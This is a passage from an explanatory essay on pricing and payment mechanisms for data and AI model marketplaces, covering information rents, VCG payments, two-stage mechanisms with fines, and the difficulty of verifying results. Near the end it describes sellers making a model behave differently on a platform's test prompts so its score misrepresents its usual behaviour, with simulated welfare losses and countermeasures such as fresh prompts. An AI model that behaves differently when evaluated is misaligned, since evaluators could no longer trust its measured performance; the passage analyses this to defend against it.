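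The report of 8 raises the total cost, meaning the buyer's error plus the sellers' costs, by 8 per cent. For leave-one-out payments the paper gives 2 per cent, but the calculation uses a report of 6 instead of 9. Total cost rises as the report moves further from the truth, so the actual increase should be more than 8 per cent.

The remedy is to pay each seller their reported cost plus an information rent, calculated as in the impossibility proof. Fan and colleagues prove that no rule that is truthful in every case and voluntary for the sellers costs the buyers less. If the platform can choose any amount of data from each seller, these payments equal Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments. If each extra dataset also adds less than the one before, the platform can divide the bill so that no buyer pays more than they gain.

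All this requires the platform to know what the improvement is worth to each buyer, which an accuracy test doesn't measure. Fan and colleagues find an impossibility similar to Myerson and Satterthwaite's when buyers' gains are also private.

### Settling the payment after the results

A buyer who has used a model for a month knows much more about its value than any test could have shown before the sale. In 2004 Claudio Mezzetti proposed a mechanism that uses information that appears after the sale. Kunimoto and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, apply it to one buyer and one seller who each have information that affects what the item is worth to both.

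The mechanism has two stages. The traders first report their information, and the broker gives the item to whoever values it more according to those reports. Whoever has the item then finds out what it is worth to them and reports that too. Each trader receives the value that the other reports having got from the item, minus an amount whose average doesn't depend on the trader's own reports. Apart from that amount, each trader ends up with their own value plus the other's, so they do best by helping the broker give the item to whoever values it more. Honesty in both stages is an equilibrium, and the payments add up to zero.

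Traders won't always take part voluntarily, though. In an example from Kunimoto and Zhang, each trader's information is a number drawn uniformly from a range, and each values the item at their own number plus a fraction of the other's. If the range is $0 to $100 and the fraction is one half, a seller whose number is $100 always keeps the item but has to pay the buyer $41.67 on average, and so would refuse to take part. Kunimoto and Zhang prove that for every fraction between 0 and 1, some traders would refuse.

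They repair the mechanism by dropping payments when no sale takes place and fining traders whose first reports turn out to be false. Suppose the seller has $40 and the buyer has $80. The item is worth $80 to the seller and $100 to the buyer, so it sells for $100. If the buyer claimed to have $60, the price would fall to $80. But if the seller had $70, the same lie would stop the sale. The seller would keep the item expecting it to be worth $100, then find that it is worth $110 and report this to the broker, who would fine the buyer. The seller has more than $60 in 40 per cent of meetings, and the lie saves the buyer $12 per meeting on average, so a fine of more than $30 makes it unprofitable.

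In this family of examples, the repaired mechanism is truthful, efficient, voluntary and unsubsidised as long as the seller's information doesn't matter much more to the buyer than the buyer's does to the seller. This condition always holds when the fraction of the seller's information that enters the buyer's valuation is at most 0.77. But the buyer gains nothing in the example above, because the price equals the item's value to them.

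Waiting for results helps only if they reveal something the trader didn't already know. If a buyer knows from the start that the item is worth $70 to them, their later report is about the same private figure, so the impossibility theorem still applies.

### Who reports the result?

Two-stage mechanisms depend on an honest report of the result, but the trader who makes that report gains nothing by being honest. A buyer who paid more after reporting a better result would understate it, so both Mezzetti's mechanism and the repaired version keep a trader's second report out of their own payment. The buyer then has no reason to lie, but also no reason to measure the result carefully, and a small bribe would be enough to change the report. Under Mezzetti's mechanism, a buyer who overstates the result by $100 raises the seller's payment by $100 at the broker's expense, and the buyer and seller can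 share the money.

Some owners can't observe the value of what they own. Kunimoto and Zhang give the example of a work of art whose worth to its owner depends on how much other people admire it. A company that blends purchased weights into its own model may have a similar problem if it can't tell how much of the next year's revenue came from the purchase.

The fines also depend on an exact match between the first reports and the result. If a model's measured gain varies by a few dollars from one test to the next, honest traders will seem to contradict each other and pay fines. The broker could ignore small discrepancies, but then traders could tell small lies without being fined.

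A broker who tests the model instead of asking the buyer faces the same noise. Shen and colleagues checked whether their platform's test led to the same choice of model as the text each model was trained on. It did in 7 of 30 cases with 5 prompts and in 23 of 30 with 25 prompts.

Sellers can also prepare for the test by making a model behave differently on the test prompts, so that its score doesn't reflect its usual behaviour. In the simulations, welfare fell to 68.9 per cent of the ideal when sellers fully controlled what the test showed. When leaked prompts corrupted a quarter of the platform's signal, welfare stayed above 96 per cent, but it fell to 61 per cent when they corrupted three quarters. Shen and colleagues recommend fresh prompts for every round and different prompts for different sellers. Their proof that honest reporting can be a seller's best strategy doesn't cover sellers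 who target the test or coordinate their reports.

Secret prompts protect the platform from sellers but also prevent sellers from checking their scores. Shen and colleagues assume that the platform has no interest in profit, but a platform that pays bonuses based on its own test could save money by scoring sellers too low. Similarly, a broker that kept the fines in a two-stage mechanism would profit from every contradiction it found. Publishing the prompts after each round would let sellers repeat the test on their own models and dispute a score that looked wrong.
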